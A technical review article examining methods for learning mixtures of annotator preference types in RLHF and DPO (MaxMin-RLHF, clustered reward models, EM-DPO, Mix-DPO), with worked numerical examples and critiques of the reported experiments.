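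Suppose every annotator compares A and B three times and picks at random each time, so there are no real types. Hard assignment with K = 2 can still settle on a split between annotators who chose A at least twice and everyone else. The refitted win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the next E-step changes no assignments. $H$ is higher for these spurious types than for the true win rate of 0.5 (−1.69 per annotator against −2.08), while the marginal log-likelihood is higher for the true rate (−2.08 against −2.16). Adding annotators would not help, since the same split appears in a population of any size. Adding comparisons per annotator would reduce the error. With 25 each, the spurious rates move to 0.58 and 0.42.

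The assignment rule also has no mixture weights. Bayes' rule would compare $\eta_k P_k(i)$ across types, but Chakraborty and colleagues compare only $P_k(i)$, which assumes that all types are equally common. As a result, the rule assigns too many annotators to small types. Suppose the majority is ten times as large as the minority, and the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the minority 10%. After three comparisons each, 2.8% of the majority have chosen B at least twice, and the rule assigns them to the minority's model. They make up 22% of the annotators on whom that model trains. The missing correction is $\log 10$, or 2.3, which is about the weight of evidence in one such comparison, so omitting it also stops mattering once each annotator has made a few dozen comparisons.

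### What one reward model does to a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on the open language model Tulu2-7B. They simulated the annotators by giving GPT-4 one of two opposing instructions. In the first dataset, P1, one group preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In P2, one group preferred concise responses and the other preferred very informative ones. In P3, one group preferred friendly, funny responses and the other preferred unfriendly ones.

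They first trained a single reward model on P1 while changing the ratio of users in the two groups. The table gives the share of test comparisons on which the model scored the preferred response higher.

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

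Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority has happened by 2:1, where the model already does slightly worse than a coin flip for them. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 lowers their accuracy by only another seven points. The majority gains about five points in all.

The two accuracies in the first row add up to 1.37, which is a little surprising. If the groups disagreed about every pair, each correct prediction for one group would be wrong for the other, and the accuracies would add up to 1. Assuming both groups judged similar pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them despite their opposed instructions, presumably because one response was better.

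The theory in the same paper predicts the direction of these results. With two groups, the pooled probability of a choice differs from a group's own probability by $(1-\eta)$ times the difference between the groups, where $\eta$ is the group's share. As that share falls from a half to one eleventh, $1-\eta$ rises from 0.50 to 0.91. The paper uses this to derive a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward parameters and the group's own. The bound is better read as an idealized case, since its proof does not account for the mismatch between a mixture and a single Bradley-Terry model.

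The same thing can happen when preferences differ but don't conflict. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. A review can be both positive and brief, but the policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

### Sixty simulated users

In the clustering experiment, each of the two groups had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Chakraborty and colleagues mixed the 60 training users, hid their group labels, and ran the loop with K = 2. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the right cluster. They report similar results on all three datasets, with a plot for P1. After learning the reward models, MaxMin-RLHF trains a single policy by repeatedly finding the user type with the lowest expected reward and taking a reinforcement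 learning step to raise it.

This is a success for the algorithm, because the data contained no group labels. But the design removed most of the difficulties that real annotators would present. Everyone in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, so there were no intermediate users, and the only variation within a group came from GPT-4's inconsistency. K was set to the true number of groups. The groups were also equally large, which is the only case where leaving out the mixture weights does no harm.

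The amount of data per user probably helped most. The project drew on 10,000 instructions for 80 users, so each user may well have made a hundred comparisons or more. Suppose that users follow their own type's preference 70% of the time on pairs where the types differ. Given two accurate models, the assignment rule misplaces 30% of users after one such comparison, 16% after five, and fewer than one in 50,000 after 101. With that much data, the hard part is getting two nearly identical models to start specializing, which the experiment shows the loop can do. The experiment provides little evidence about annotators with ten comparisons each, and in at least one later test the algorithm's results were close to chance.

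The single reward model fails worst at a ratio of 10:1, but the clustering experiment used 1:1. That experiment therefore did not test whether hard assignment would find a minority of one user in eleven, which is the case that motivates the method.

A small type is also a problem for the M-step, since its model trains on data from very few people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that such a model can overfit and then distort the next round of assignments. They work with robot movements that users label good or bad, but their E-step is close to the one above, with fixed mixture weights added. To counter this overfitting, they use a "leaky" M-step, which counts each annotator fully towards the assigned type and with a small weight $\nu$ towards every other type. They prove that every step still raises a single objective, which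 is the lower bound from the derivation of EM with the responsibilities restricted to one high value for the assigned type and one low value for the rest.

The leak affects small types more than large ones. With 60 users and $\nu = 0.05$, outside users contribute as much as 1.5 members would to a type of 30, and as much as 2.85 members would to a type of three, which is almost as much as its own members contribute. The leak protects against overfitting, but it also pulls a genuine small minority towards everyone else.

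### A shared representation and a guarantee

The other proposal, by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, starts from the sum of maxima and states it explicitly as the objective. The idea comes from federated learning, where researchers had used it to train a few shared models for many users' devices. The main difference from MaxMin-RLHF is that the types share most of their reward model:

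$$r_k(x,y) = \langle \psi(x,y), \theta_k \rangle.$$

Here $\psi$ is a *representation*, a function that turns a prompt and response into a vector of $d$ numbers, and $\theta_k$ holds type $k$'s weight for each number. The procedure first learns $\psi$ from everyone's comparisons while fitting a separate weight vector for each annotator. It then freezes $\psi$, discards the individual vectors, and looks for the K vectors and the assignment that maximize $H$. Only $d$ numbers have to be estimated for a type with few annotators, because the features are learned from the whole population. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later added a shared feature extractor to the max-min method, though it takes the groups as given.

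Park and colleagues prove a bound on how much annotators lose by receiving their type's policy instead of the best policy for them personally. Let each annotator make $m$ comparisons. Leaving out constants, the average loss in expected reward is, with high probability, at most of the order

$$\left( \frac{dK \log (m/d) + \log K}{m} + \Delta^2 + \varepsilon \right)^{1/4}.$$

The term $\Delta$ measures how much annotators differ from the others in their cluster. For each annotator, it is the largest difference, over all reward functions in the class, between the average log-likelihood of that person's comparisons and that of the cluster's. The term $\varepsilon$ covers errors in the representation and shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. Raising K increases the bound's first term, because there are more vectors to estimate, but reduces $\Delta$, because the clusters become more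 uniform. The bound can't be used to choose K in practice, since its constants and $\Delta$ are unknown.

The first term depends on the number of comparisons per annotator, so recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. It shrinks only with the fourth root of that number, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many comparisons from each person. The corresponding bound for a separate reward model per annotator has a square root, so four times as many are enough. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to having to allow for every possible assignment of annotators to clusters. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that clustering is worse than full personalization, but they also give no theoretical reason to think it is better.

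The conditions for the guarantee are demanding. Some are standard: the true rewards must have the assumed form, the data must determine the representation up to a rotation, and the comparisons must cover the responses that any candidate policy might produce. Another condition, called diversity, is that the annotators' true weight vectors spread out over all $d$ dimensions. If annotators fall into K types whose members share a vector, the vectors span at most K dimensions, so this condition fails whenever $d$ is larger than K. With two types, the guarantee applies only if the representation has at most two numbers. One could build such a representation, for instance from the two reward functions themselves, but a language model supplies thousands of features.

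The guarantee applies to the exact maximizer of $H$, which alternating between assignments and refits may not find. For practical use, Park and colleagues provide ClusterDPO, which trains K policies directly, without explicit reward models. It starts each policy with DPO on the comparisons of one randomly chosen annotator. In every round it draws K annotators at random, assigns each to the policy whose implicit rewards best explain that annotator's choices, and takes a few gradient steps on those annotators' data. After the last round it assigns every annotator to a policy. This is a small-batch version of the same loop, and the guarantee doesn't extend to it.

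### Tests on real annotators

The Reddit summarization comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020 include annotator identifiers, so they suit both methods. Park and colleagues took the five workers with the most comparisons and sampled 5,373 from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They trained reward models based on GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 3 8B, with two clusters. With LLaMA 3, the clustered models predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward model (p < 0.006). This held when they also trained the upper layers of the language model. Freezing the whole network and fitting only a final linear layer gave worse results.

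This is evidence that dividing annotators can improve predictions for real people, but it is a weak test of the search for types. Five people can be divided into two non-empty groups in only 15 ways, so one could try them all. Nobody knows the annotators' true types, or whether they have any. Five annotators also can't satisfy the diversity condition for a representation with thousands of dimensions, so the theory doesn't explain the result.

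Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (January 2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used the same dataset with more workers and a smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B. They trained a reward model together with a 16-number vector for each of 21 workers, divided the workers into two groups by the similarity of their vectors, and trained a reward model for each group. The single model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test comparisons, and the two group models did so in 53.2% and 52.7%.

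Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that clustering helps, but call the work preliminary. They report gains of 1.1 and 0.6 points without error bars, and include no control in which the 21 workers were divided at random. A bigger problem is that all three models are barely better than guessing. A reward model that has learned so little about summaries in general is weak evidence of how the tastes of the people judging them differ.

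The experiment also doesn't quite test the algorithm it was meant to verify. It grouped workers by the similarity of their vectors, whereas Park and colleagues assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices. Shashidhar and colleagues also print the objective without the inner maximum over types. Taken literally, that objective would fit every type's model to all the annotators, so all K models would come out the same.

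## EM-DPO: soft assignment and K policies

EM-DPO weights each annotator's comparisons by the annotator's responsibilities, which preserves the uncertainty about the annotator's type that hard assignment discards. It fits K language models directly, without reward models. Chidambaram and colleagues first posted the paper in May 2024 and rewrote it in October 2025, replacing a toy experiment with tests on a language model. They published it in 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning.

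### Implicit rewards in the likelihood

EM needs only one thing from each type's model, which is the probability that a person of that type would make a given choice. In the methods of early 2024 this probability usually came from a reward model, but it can also come from a policy. Let $\pi_k$ be the best policy for type $k$'s reward function, given the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. By the DPO derivation, the difference between two rewards for the same prompt equals the difference between that policy's implicit rewards, so

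$$p_k(i,j) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y^w_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_{ij} \mid x_{ij})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y^l_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}\right).$$

The intractable constant $Z_k(x)$ differs between types, but it cancels before the likelihood sums over types because each probability compares two responses under a single type.

Substituting this formula into the annotator-level marginal likelihood leaves only the K policies and K mixture weights unknown. Maximizing the likelihood trains the policies, so no reinforcement learning step is needed afterward.

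The same substitution works for other methods that use only reward differences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses it to extend a reward-modeling method for graded answers to DPO. In a forerunner to mixtures of policies, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) fitted a mixture of two copies of a small generative model to comparisons from two simulated annotators. They recovered both annotators' preferences without labels showing who had made each comparison. EM-DPO, by contrast, needs the comparisons grouped by annotator, because it assigns a type to each annotator.

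### One round of training

EM-DPO starts with K copies of the reference policy and gives each type a weight of $1/K$. If the copies stayed identical, all types would get the same update and training would remain at a saddle point. Dumoulin and colleagues avoided this by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each copy, and Chidambaram and colleagues by starting from a k-means grouping of the annotators.

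The E-step computes the log-probability of every response in the data under all K policies and the reference policy. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute each annotator's responsibilities $\gamma_{ik}$, and the weight update sets each $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues derive both formulas using the standard EM approach of Dempster and colleagues, so these two steps are the same as in a classical mixture model.

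The M-step minimizes K weighted DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\pi_k) = -\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log p_k(i,j).$$

This is ordinary DPO on the whole dataset, with the loss on each of annotator $i$'s comparisons multiplied by $\gamma_{ik}$. Each policy has its own parameters, so a developer can train the K policies one after another or on separate machines. If the policies are instead set up to share some parameters, the K losses have to be minimized together.

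After the last round, the method returns the K policies and every annotator's responsibilities. For users whose type is unknown, a further step merges the policies into one that minimizes the largest regret across types.

The 2024 version handled only comparisons. The 2025 version also accepts choices of one response from a larger set, using the first step of the Plackett-Luce model. If an annotator picks $y^w$ from a set $S$ of responses, the probability of that choice is

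$$P_k(y^w \mid x, S) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)}\big)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\big)}.$$

With two responses, this reduces to the logistic formula. With three responses whose implicit rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the probability that the first is chosen is $e/(e+2)$, or about 0.58. The annotator doesn't have to rank the rejected responses. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The reason for the extension is a theorem about when the types can be identified from choices among three options.

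### Prompts must not depend on the type

Strictly, the probability of an annotator's data includes the probability of seeing those prompts. If type $k$ gets prompt $x$ with probability $\rho_k(x)$, the term for type $k$ in Bayes' rule has an extra factor $\prod_j \rho_k(x_{ij})$. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that annotators get their prompts at random, so this factor is the same for all types and cancels.

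A company that sends medical prompts to clinicians breaks the assumption. Suppose that half of the annotators are clinicians, and that 80% of clinicians' prompts are medical, compared with 20% of everyone else's. If an annotator has received five prompts, all medical, the odds are 1,024 to one that the annotator is a clinician, even before they make any choices. EM-DPO would start from even odds, so many of the clinicians' medical judgements would count towards the other type's policy, especially if each annotator made only a few comparisons. The 2024 version mentions this risk and says that companies may match prompts to annotators' skills to get more accurate data. The assumption is even less plausible for comparisons collected from a chatbot's users, who write their own prompts.

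### What beta does to the responsibilities

The algorithm box in the 2025 version leaves $\beta$ out of the choice probability. The derivations in that version's appendix and in the 2024 version include it, and its listed value in the language model experiments is 0.1. The omission is probably a slip, but it makes a significant difference for anyone who implements the method from the box.

Suppose policy 1 has doubled the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference policy and halved that of the rejected one, and policy 2 has done the opposite. The difference in log ratios is $\log 4$, or 1.39, under policy 1 and $-1.39$ under policy 2. The probability of the observed choice is then 0.8 under policy 1 and 0.2 under policy 2 if $\beta$ is 1, or 0.535 and 0.465 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose also that an annotator made 32 such comparisons, choosing the response favored by policy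 1 in 20 of them and the one favored by policy 2 in 12. With equal mixture weights, the odds in favor of type 1 are 65,536 to one if $\beta$ is 1, which is nearly a hard assignment, and about three to one if $\beta$ is 0.1, which is a responsibility of about 0.75.

That calculation holds the policies fixed, but training changes them. For any reward function and any $\beta$, there is a policy whose implicit rewards match that function; with a smaller $\beta$, the policy just has to move further from the reference. If the policies were flexible enough and trained to convergence, $\beta$ would therefore have no effect on the responsibilities. Language model training usually stops long before that. Chidambaram and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and RMSprop, which rescales gradients to a similar size. The first steps therefore move the policies about equally far regardless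 of $\beta$, so the early implicit rewards are roughly proportional to $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first responsibilities will be nearly uniform, and the types will be slow to separate.

Using different values of $\beta$ in the two steps is a worse problem. If someone copied the E-step from the box, where $\beta$ is in effect 1, and ran the M-step with a standard DPO trainer set to 0.1, the responsibilities would be far too sharp for the models they came from, and the proof that the likelihood never falls would no longer apply.

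For example, suppose a very large population has two equally common types that choose A over B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and everyone compares A and B three times. With the right $\beta$, EM has a fixed point at the true rates. If only the E-step uses a wrong $\beta$, and that $\beta$ is ten times too large, the estimates settle at 0.79 and 0.21. If the E-step's $\beta$ is below about 76% of the right value, both estimates drift to 0.5 and the two types merge.

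Serov, Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures*, found the same two failures in mixtures of normal distributions fitted with the wrong noise variance. The parallel is close because, in an equal-weight mixture, the M-step sets each mean to a weighted average whatever the assumed variance, so a wrong variance affects the estimated means only through the responsibilities. If the assumed variance is too small, the estimated means move away from the true ones. If it is too large, they can merge. With two symmetric types, merging begins once the assumed variance is more than (1 + signal-to-noise ratio) times the true one. When the ratio is lower, each observation reveals less about its type, and a smaller overestimate of the variance is enough to merge the means.

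### Hard and soft assignment compared

Serov and colleagues also show that hard assignment is the limit of this family as the assumed variance goes to zero. In the A-and-B population, hard assignment gives the same wrong rates of 0.79 and 0.21 as the tenfold error in $\beta$. Some members of each type chose the other type's favorite at least twice by chance, and hard assignment moves them to that other type, so it overstates the difference between the types.

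Only more comparisons from each annotator correct this. The estimate for the first type is 0.75 with five comparisons per person, 0.71 with ten and 0.70 with 32. More comparisons help because they move the responsibilities closer to 0 or 1, so rounding changes them less. Suppose the two types are equally common and each comparison favors an annotator's true type by 0.1 in log-likelihood. The true type then has a responsibility of 0.96 after 32 comparisons, which is already close to 1, but only 0.52 after one comparison, so rounding it up to 1 treats almost no evidence as certainty.

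Kim and colleagues show that each annotator's log-likelihood exceeds the hard-assignment objective, with mixture weights included, by exactly the negative logarithm of the assigned type's responsibility. In this example, the difference is 0.64 after one comparison and 0.04 after 32.

Hard assignment is also biased toward types of equal size. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2013; first published in 1997) splits the loss that hard assignment minimizes into two parts. One measures how badly each type's model fits the data assigned to it. The other falls as the assignment becomes more informative, and for two types it is lowest when each gets half the data. An even split lowers the loss by one bit per data point, and a 10:1 split by only 0.44 bits. Minimizing the loss may therefore produce a more even split with worse-fitting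 models. Adding mixture weights removes this bias, but MaxMin-RLHF doesn't have them. Kearns and colleagues also argue that hard assignment tends to find types that overlap less than those EM finds, as in the A-and-B population.

Soft assignment still has some of the problems of hard assignment. In the three-annotator example, both methods send the second type's reward gap to minus infinity, though soft EM takes longer. Stopping soft EM after a few iterations gives a usable estimate, but only because the algorithm hasn't converged.

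### Does soft EM have better guarantees?

EM never lowers the marginal likelihood, and Wu showed in 1983 that under mild conditions the likelihood converges to its value at a stationary point, which need not be the best one. Hard assignment has a matching guarantee for its own objective, the sum of maxima, and can also stop at a suboptimal point. Chidambaram and colleagues say that EM gives their method better theoretical guarantees than the hard clustering of Chakraborty and colleagues and of Park and colleagues, but this is hard to defend as a statement about optimization. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves list sensitivity to the starting point and convergence to saddle points among the limitations of EM-DPO.

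EM's main advantage over hard assignment is that it maximizes the marginal likelihood. If the model is correct and identifiable, the marginal likelihood of a large population is highest at the true types. The hard-assignment objective generally has its maximum elsewhere, so even a perfect optimizer would return the wrong types. Serov and colleagues demonstrate this with two portrait images, adding so much noise that no single observation reveals which portrait it came from. Given ten million observations, EM recovered both portraits, while k-means returned something that looked like noise. In a related simulation, they started k-means from the true means. Once the noise was strong enough, its error stopped falling as the sample grew, while EM's kept falling. When each observation was informative, however, the error of hard assignment shrank exponentially fast.

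These results apply to normal distributions with equal weights, and no one has proved the counterpart for Bradley-Terry mixtures of language models. But the A-and-B population suggests that the pattern carries over. Soft assignment should matter when annotators make three or five comparisons each, and hardly at all when they make fifty.

The guarantee is also weaker for language models. Bohne and colleagues give a convergence theorem for their own mixture of DPO policies, and note that an M-step based on random batches raises the lower bound only in expectation. Their conditions include coercivity, which normally means the objective gets worse without limit as the parameters grow. The three-annotator example violates this condition because the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap goes to infinity. The EM-DPO paper also has no counterpart to Park and colleagues' bound on how much reward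 annotators lose, though that bound requires demanding conditions.

Chidambaram and colleagues didn't compare EM-DPO with hard-assignment EM, so their experiments don't show how much the difference matters in practice. Others have kept using hard assignment. In October 2025, for instance, Aouad and colleagues adapted the loop of Chakraborty and colleagues for one of the methods in their study.

The closest thing to a test is an ablation by Kim and colleagues, who compared hard assignment with their leaky version on 30 simulated users in each of four robot environments. The leak raised average welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.008 to 0.032. For the worst-off 30% of users, it raised welfare from 0.364 to 0.481 in one environment but made little difference in the other three, with gains of at most 0.032. These results support the idea that assigning each annotator wholly to one type can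 hurt. They don't show that responsibilities are the right remedy, because the leak gives every user the same small weight in the other types, however clear that user's type is.

### Four countries and 1,500 simulated users

The main test of EM-DPO on a language model uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international polling questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from four countries, which are the hidden types: 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan.

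Each simulated annotator answered 32 questions, choosing each answer with the probabilities found in their country's poll. One of the other answers, picked at random, became the rejected response. When asked about using the army against drug traffickers, for example, a Mexican annotator would say "support" 84% of the time, "oppose" 13% of the time, and refuse to answer or say they didn't know the remaining 3%. The 1,500 training annotators produced 48,000 comparisons. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of every question, and the 400 test annotators saw phrasings that hadn't appeared in training. The underlying questions were the same, so the test measures how well the policies learned each country's answers to known questions, but not whether they could predict its views on new ones.

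This way of simulating choices fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Given the pair "support" and "oppose", a Mexican annotator prefers "support" with probability $84/97$, or 0.87. But it doesn't fully satisfy the independence assumption, because the pair alone is evidence about the annotator's country, which EM-DPO ignores. If every other answer is equally likely to be the rejected one, the pair "oppose" and "don't know" comes up 8% of the time in Mexico, but 43.5% of the time in a country with the percentages for support and opposition reversed. This problem comes from the simulation, since real annotators would usually see pairs that someone else had chosen.

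Chidambaram and colleagues ran EM-DPO on Mistral 7B with $\beta = 0.1$ and five EM iterations. They set K to 4 after looking at validation data from each country. They compared EM-DPO with three alternatives. Plain DPO trains one policy on everyone's data. The k-means baseline groups users by the average embedding of the answers they preferred and trains a policy for each group. The true-label version trains one policy per country, using country labels that the other methods don't receive.

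They measured accuracy and the average *reward margin*. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. For a method with several policies, each country's score comes from whichever policy has the highest margin on that country's evaluation data. The table gives the margin followed by the accuracy.

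| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.613, 68.1% | 1.139, 73.2% | 1.187, 75.4% | 1.187, 75.4% |
| k-means, then DPO | 0.750, 70.2% | 1.228, 71.8% | 1.307, 74.7% | 1.163, 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 0.853, 71.0% | 1.474, 71.5% | 1.558, 74.7% | 1.617, 76.7% |
| DPO with true labels | 0.733, 70.3% | 1.302, 74.0% | 1.233, 73.8% | 1.183, 77.9% |

EM-DPO has the largest margin in every country, and its average margin is a third higher than that of plain DPO. Its average accuracy is less than half a point higher. Compared with plain DPO, its accuracy is 2.9 points higher in Britain and 1.3 points higher in Pakistan, but 1.7 points lower in Indonesia and 0.7 points lower in Mexico. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is about 2.8 points, so none of the accuracy differences is clearly more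 than noise.

Margins can grow without any change in accuracy, because multiplying all of a policy's implicit rewards by 1.3 increases its margins by 30% and leaves every prediction the same. A larger margin also doesn't necessarily mean a better fit. For the Mexican question, the correct reward gap between "support" and "oppose" is $\log(84/13)$, or 1.87, which gives an average margin of 1.37. A policy with a gap of 4 would have an average margin of 2.93 and the same accuracy, but its overconfidence would raise the loss from 0.39 to 0.55. The held-out likelihood would have shown whether EM-DPO's larger margins were an improvement.

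EM-DPO's margins may be larger than plain DPO's because it trained for longer. The settings list one training epoch and five EM iterations, so each EM-DPO policy may have gone through the data up to five times as often as the plain DPO policy. Longer training could also explain why EM-DPO has larger margins than the policies trained with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest instead that EM-DPO found structure within the countries that the labels miss. In that case, its accuracy should also be higher, but on average it is half a point lower.

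The scoring rule also favors any method with several policies. Plain DPO is scored on its single policy, while EM-DPO gets the best of four for each country, and the k-means baseline, which used only two clusters, gets the best of two. Even if the policies in an ensemble were equally good and their scores differed only through independent random variation, the best of four would score about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of two about half a standard deviation. A fair control would divide the users at random into four groups, train a policy on each, and score them in the same way. The rule affects the choice of K as well, since the maximum over more policies tends to be higher. Validation margins peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend.

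Choosing the best policy for each country also leaves the responsibilities out of the evaluation. A deployed system would have to infer a new user's type from their choices. The experiment could have tested this by using some of each test user's 32 answers to select a policy and the rest to score it. As it stands, the scores don't show whether the E-step grouped the users by country.

Training with the true country labels raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 74.0%, so even a perfect grouping would have gained only about one point. Perhaps the four countries give the same most common answer to most of the questions, in which case a single policy can answer nearly all of them correctly.

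### The 2024 toy problem

The experiment in the 2024 version is much smaller, but it does test whether EM-DPO finds the annotator types. It is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which an agent sees some numbers describing the situation and picks one of several options. There were three options and three types of annotator, with expected shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each type preferred a different option, whose reward for that type was ten times the sum of three random numbers between 0 and 1. The other two options had a reward of zero. Two hundred annotators made ten comparisons each. Small neural networks replaced language models, and $\beta$ was 1.

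The actual shares in the sample were 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%, and the mixture weights converged to exactly these values. Plain DPO learned a policy that served only the largest group. The smallest group had 26 members, so EM-DPO can find a minority of that size. The clustering experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues couldn't show this because its groups were equal in size.

The types were easy to tell apart, however. The average reward gap between an annotator's favorite and another option was 15, and with that gap the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the annotator will pick the other option about once in three million comparisons. At least one of an annotator's ten comparisons almost always included the favorite. Once the policies were accurate, nearly every annotator's responsibilities would therefore have been close to 0 or 1, and hard assignment would presumably have done just as well.

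GlobalOpinionQA is more realistic because choices are noisy and the types agree on many questions, but each annotator still made 32 comparisons. Soft assignment should help most when annotators have noisy preferences and make only three or five comparisons each, and neither experiment covers that case. The 2025 version includes a test on simulated personalities with a single choice per user, but with so little data it is no longer certain that the types can be recovered.

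## 2025: types assigned to single comparisons, and weights that depend on the prompt

EM-DPO and the hard-assignment methods need to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, and many public datasets don't record this. In 2025 two groups removed this requirement by assigning a type to each comparison instead of each annotator. Bohne and colleagues did this for DPO policies, and Shen, Yao and colleagues did it for reward models in *MiCRo*. Both methods also let the mixture weights depend on the prompt.

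Take one comparison in which an annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$ for the prompt $x$. Let $p_k$ be the probability of that choice under type $k$, and $\eta_k(x)$ the weight of type $k$ for this prompt. The responsibility is then

$$\gamma_k = \frac{\eta_k(x)\,p_k}{\sum_l \eta_l(x)\,p_l}.$$

The formula resembles EM-DPO's but lacks the product over the annotator's other choices. In the 80/20 population, three B choices by one annotator therefore no longer make the minority type nearly certain. Each choice gives that type a responsibility of 69%, whatever the annotator chose in the other two comparisons.

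The prompt has to make up for this loss. It can do so when the disagreement is between tasks or criteria, but it helps much less when people with different tastes answer the same prompts. In that case, it may be impossible to identify the types from single comparisons.

### The bound and the gate

Bohne and colleagues start from the same lower bound as classical EM, applied to each comparison separately:

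$$\log \sum_k \eta_k(x)\,p_k \;\ge\; \sum_k q_k \log p_k \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \eta(x)\big).$$

The first term on the right is larger when $q$ puts more weight on types that give the observed choice high probability. The second penalizes $q$ for differing from the model's weights before the choice is observed. As before, the E-step sets $q_k = \gamma_k$.

The method has two versions. In Mix-DPO, the weights are the same for all prompts, and the M-step sets each weight to its type's average responsibility. In MoE-DPO (MoE stands for "mixture of experts", and each expert is one type's model), a gating network computes the weights from the prompt. The M-step trains this network to maximize $\sum_k \gamma_k \log \eta_k(x)$ over the data, which is ordinary classifier training with the responsibilities as soft labels and only the prompt as input.

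A gate that is too flexible becomes overconfident about which type applies to a prompt. Suppose a prompt appears in only one comparison, and two types assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the observed choice. If the gate can fit each prompt separately, the M-step sets its weights equal to the responsibilities, moving them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. The next E-step counts the same choice again, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds they are about 58 to one, although the single comparison supports odds of only 1.5 to one. The gate is useful only if it has to generalize across prompts, as the small linear gate in the MoE-DPO experiments does.

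### What the expert policies are trained towards

The policy update is where Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO differ from EM-DPO, and the derivation has a problem. Bohne and colleagues want one overall policy, which is the weighted average of the experts, and they give it one overall reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log \sum_k \eta_k(x)\, e^{r_k(x,y)}.$$

They then split the objective into one part per expert. Expert $k$ maximizes a corrected reward, minus the usual penalty for leaving its reference policy:

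$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \log \frac{s_k(x,y)}{\eta_k(x)}, \qquad s_k(x,y) = \frac{\eta_k(x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)}}{\sum_l \eta_l(x)\,e^{r_l(x,y)}}.$$

The denominator of $s_k$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, so the logarithm equals $r_k - r$ and the corrected reward is $r$ for every expert. If the experts also share a reference policy, they have the same best policy, and nothing in this objective makes them specialize.

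If type 1 gives A a reward of 1.1 and B a reward of −1.1, and an equally common type 2 does the reverse, the overall reward is the same for A and B, and the best policy for both experts is the reference policy. The overall reward also depends on the absolute level of each type's rewards. Adding 5 to both of type 1's rewards changes none of its choice probabilities, but makes the overall reward follow type 1 almost completely.

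As printed, the theorem for the optimal expert policy has the expert's own reward $r_k$ in the exponent, which would lead back to EM-DPO's update, but its proof uses $\tilde r_k$. The final loss is a DPO loss weighted by responsibility, with the shares $s_k$ as extra factors next to the implicit rewards. When the experts start as identical copies, these factors cancel, and the loss is EM-DPO's M-step with a responsibility for each comparison. Any specialization has to come from these responsibilities. A developer who wants separate policies can leave out the correction and give each expert the plain weighted DPO loss.

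### Movie reviews with three criteria

Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on IMDb film reviews. They sampled completions for 25,000 prompts and automatically labeled pairs by three criteria: positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The types therefore represented criteria rather than people. The main version, a single network with three output heads, trained for three epochs with weights that started at one third. The table gives average scores on 10,000 test prompts.

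| Policy | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, all heads | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Mix-DPO, weights fixed at 1/3 | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Head 0 alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |

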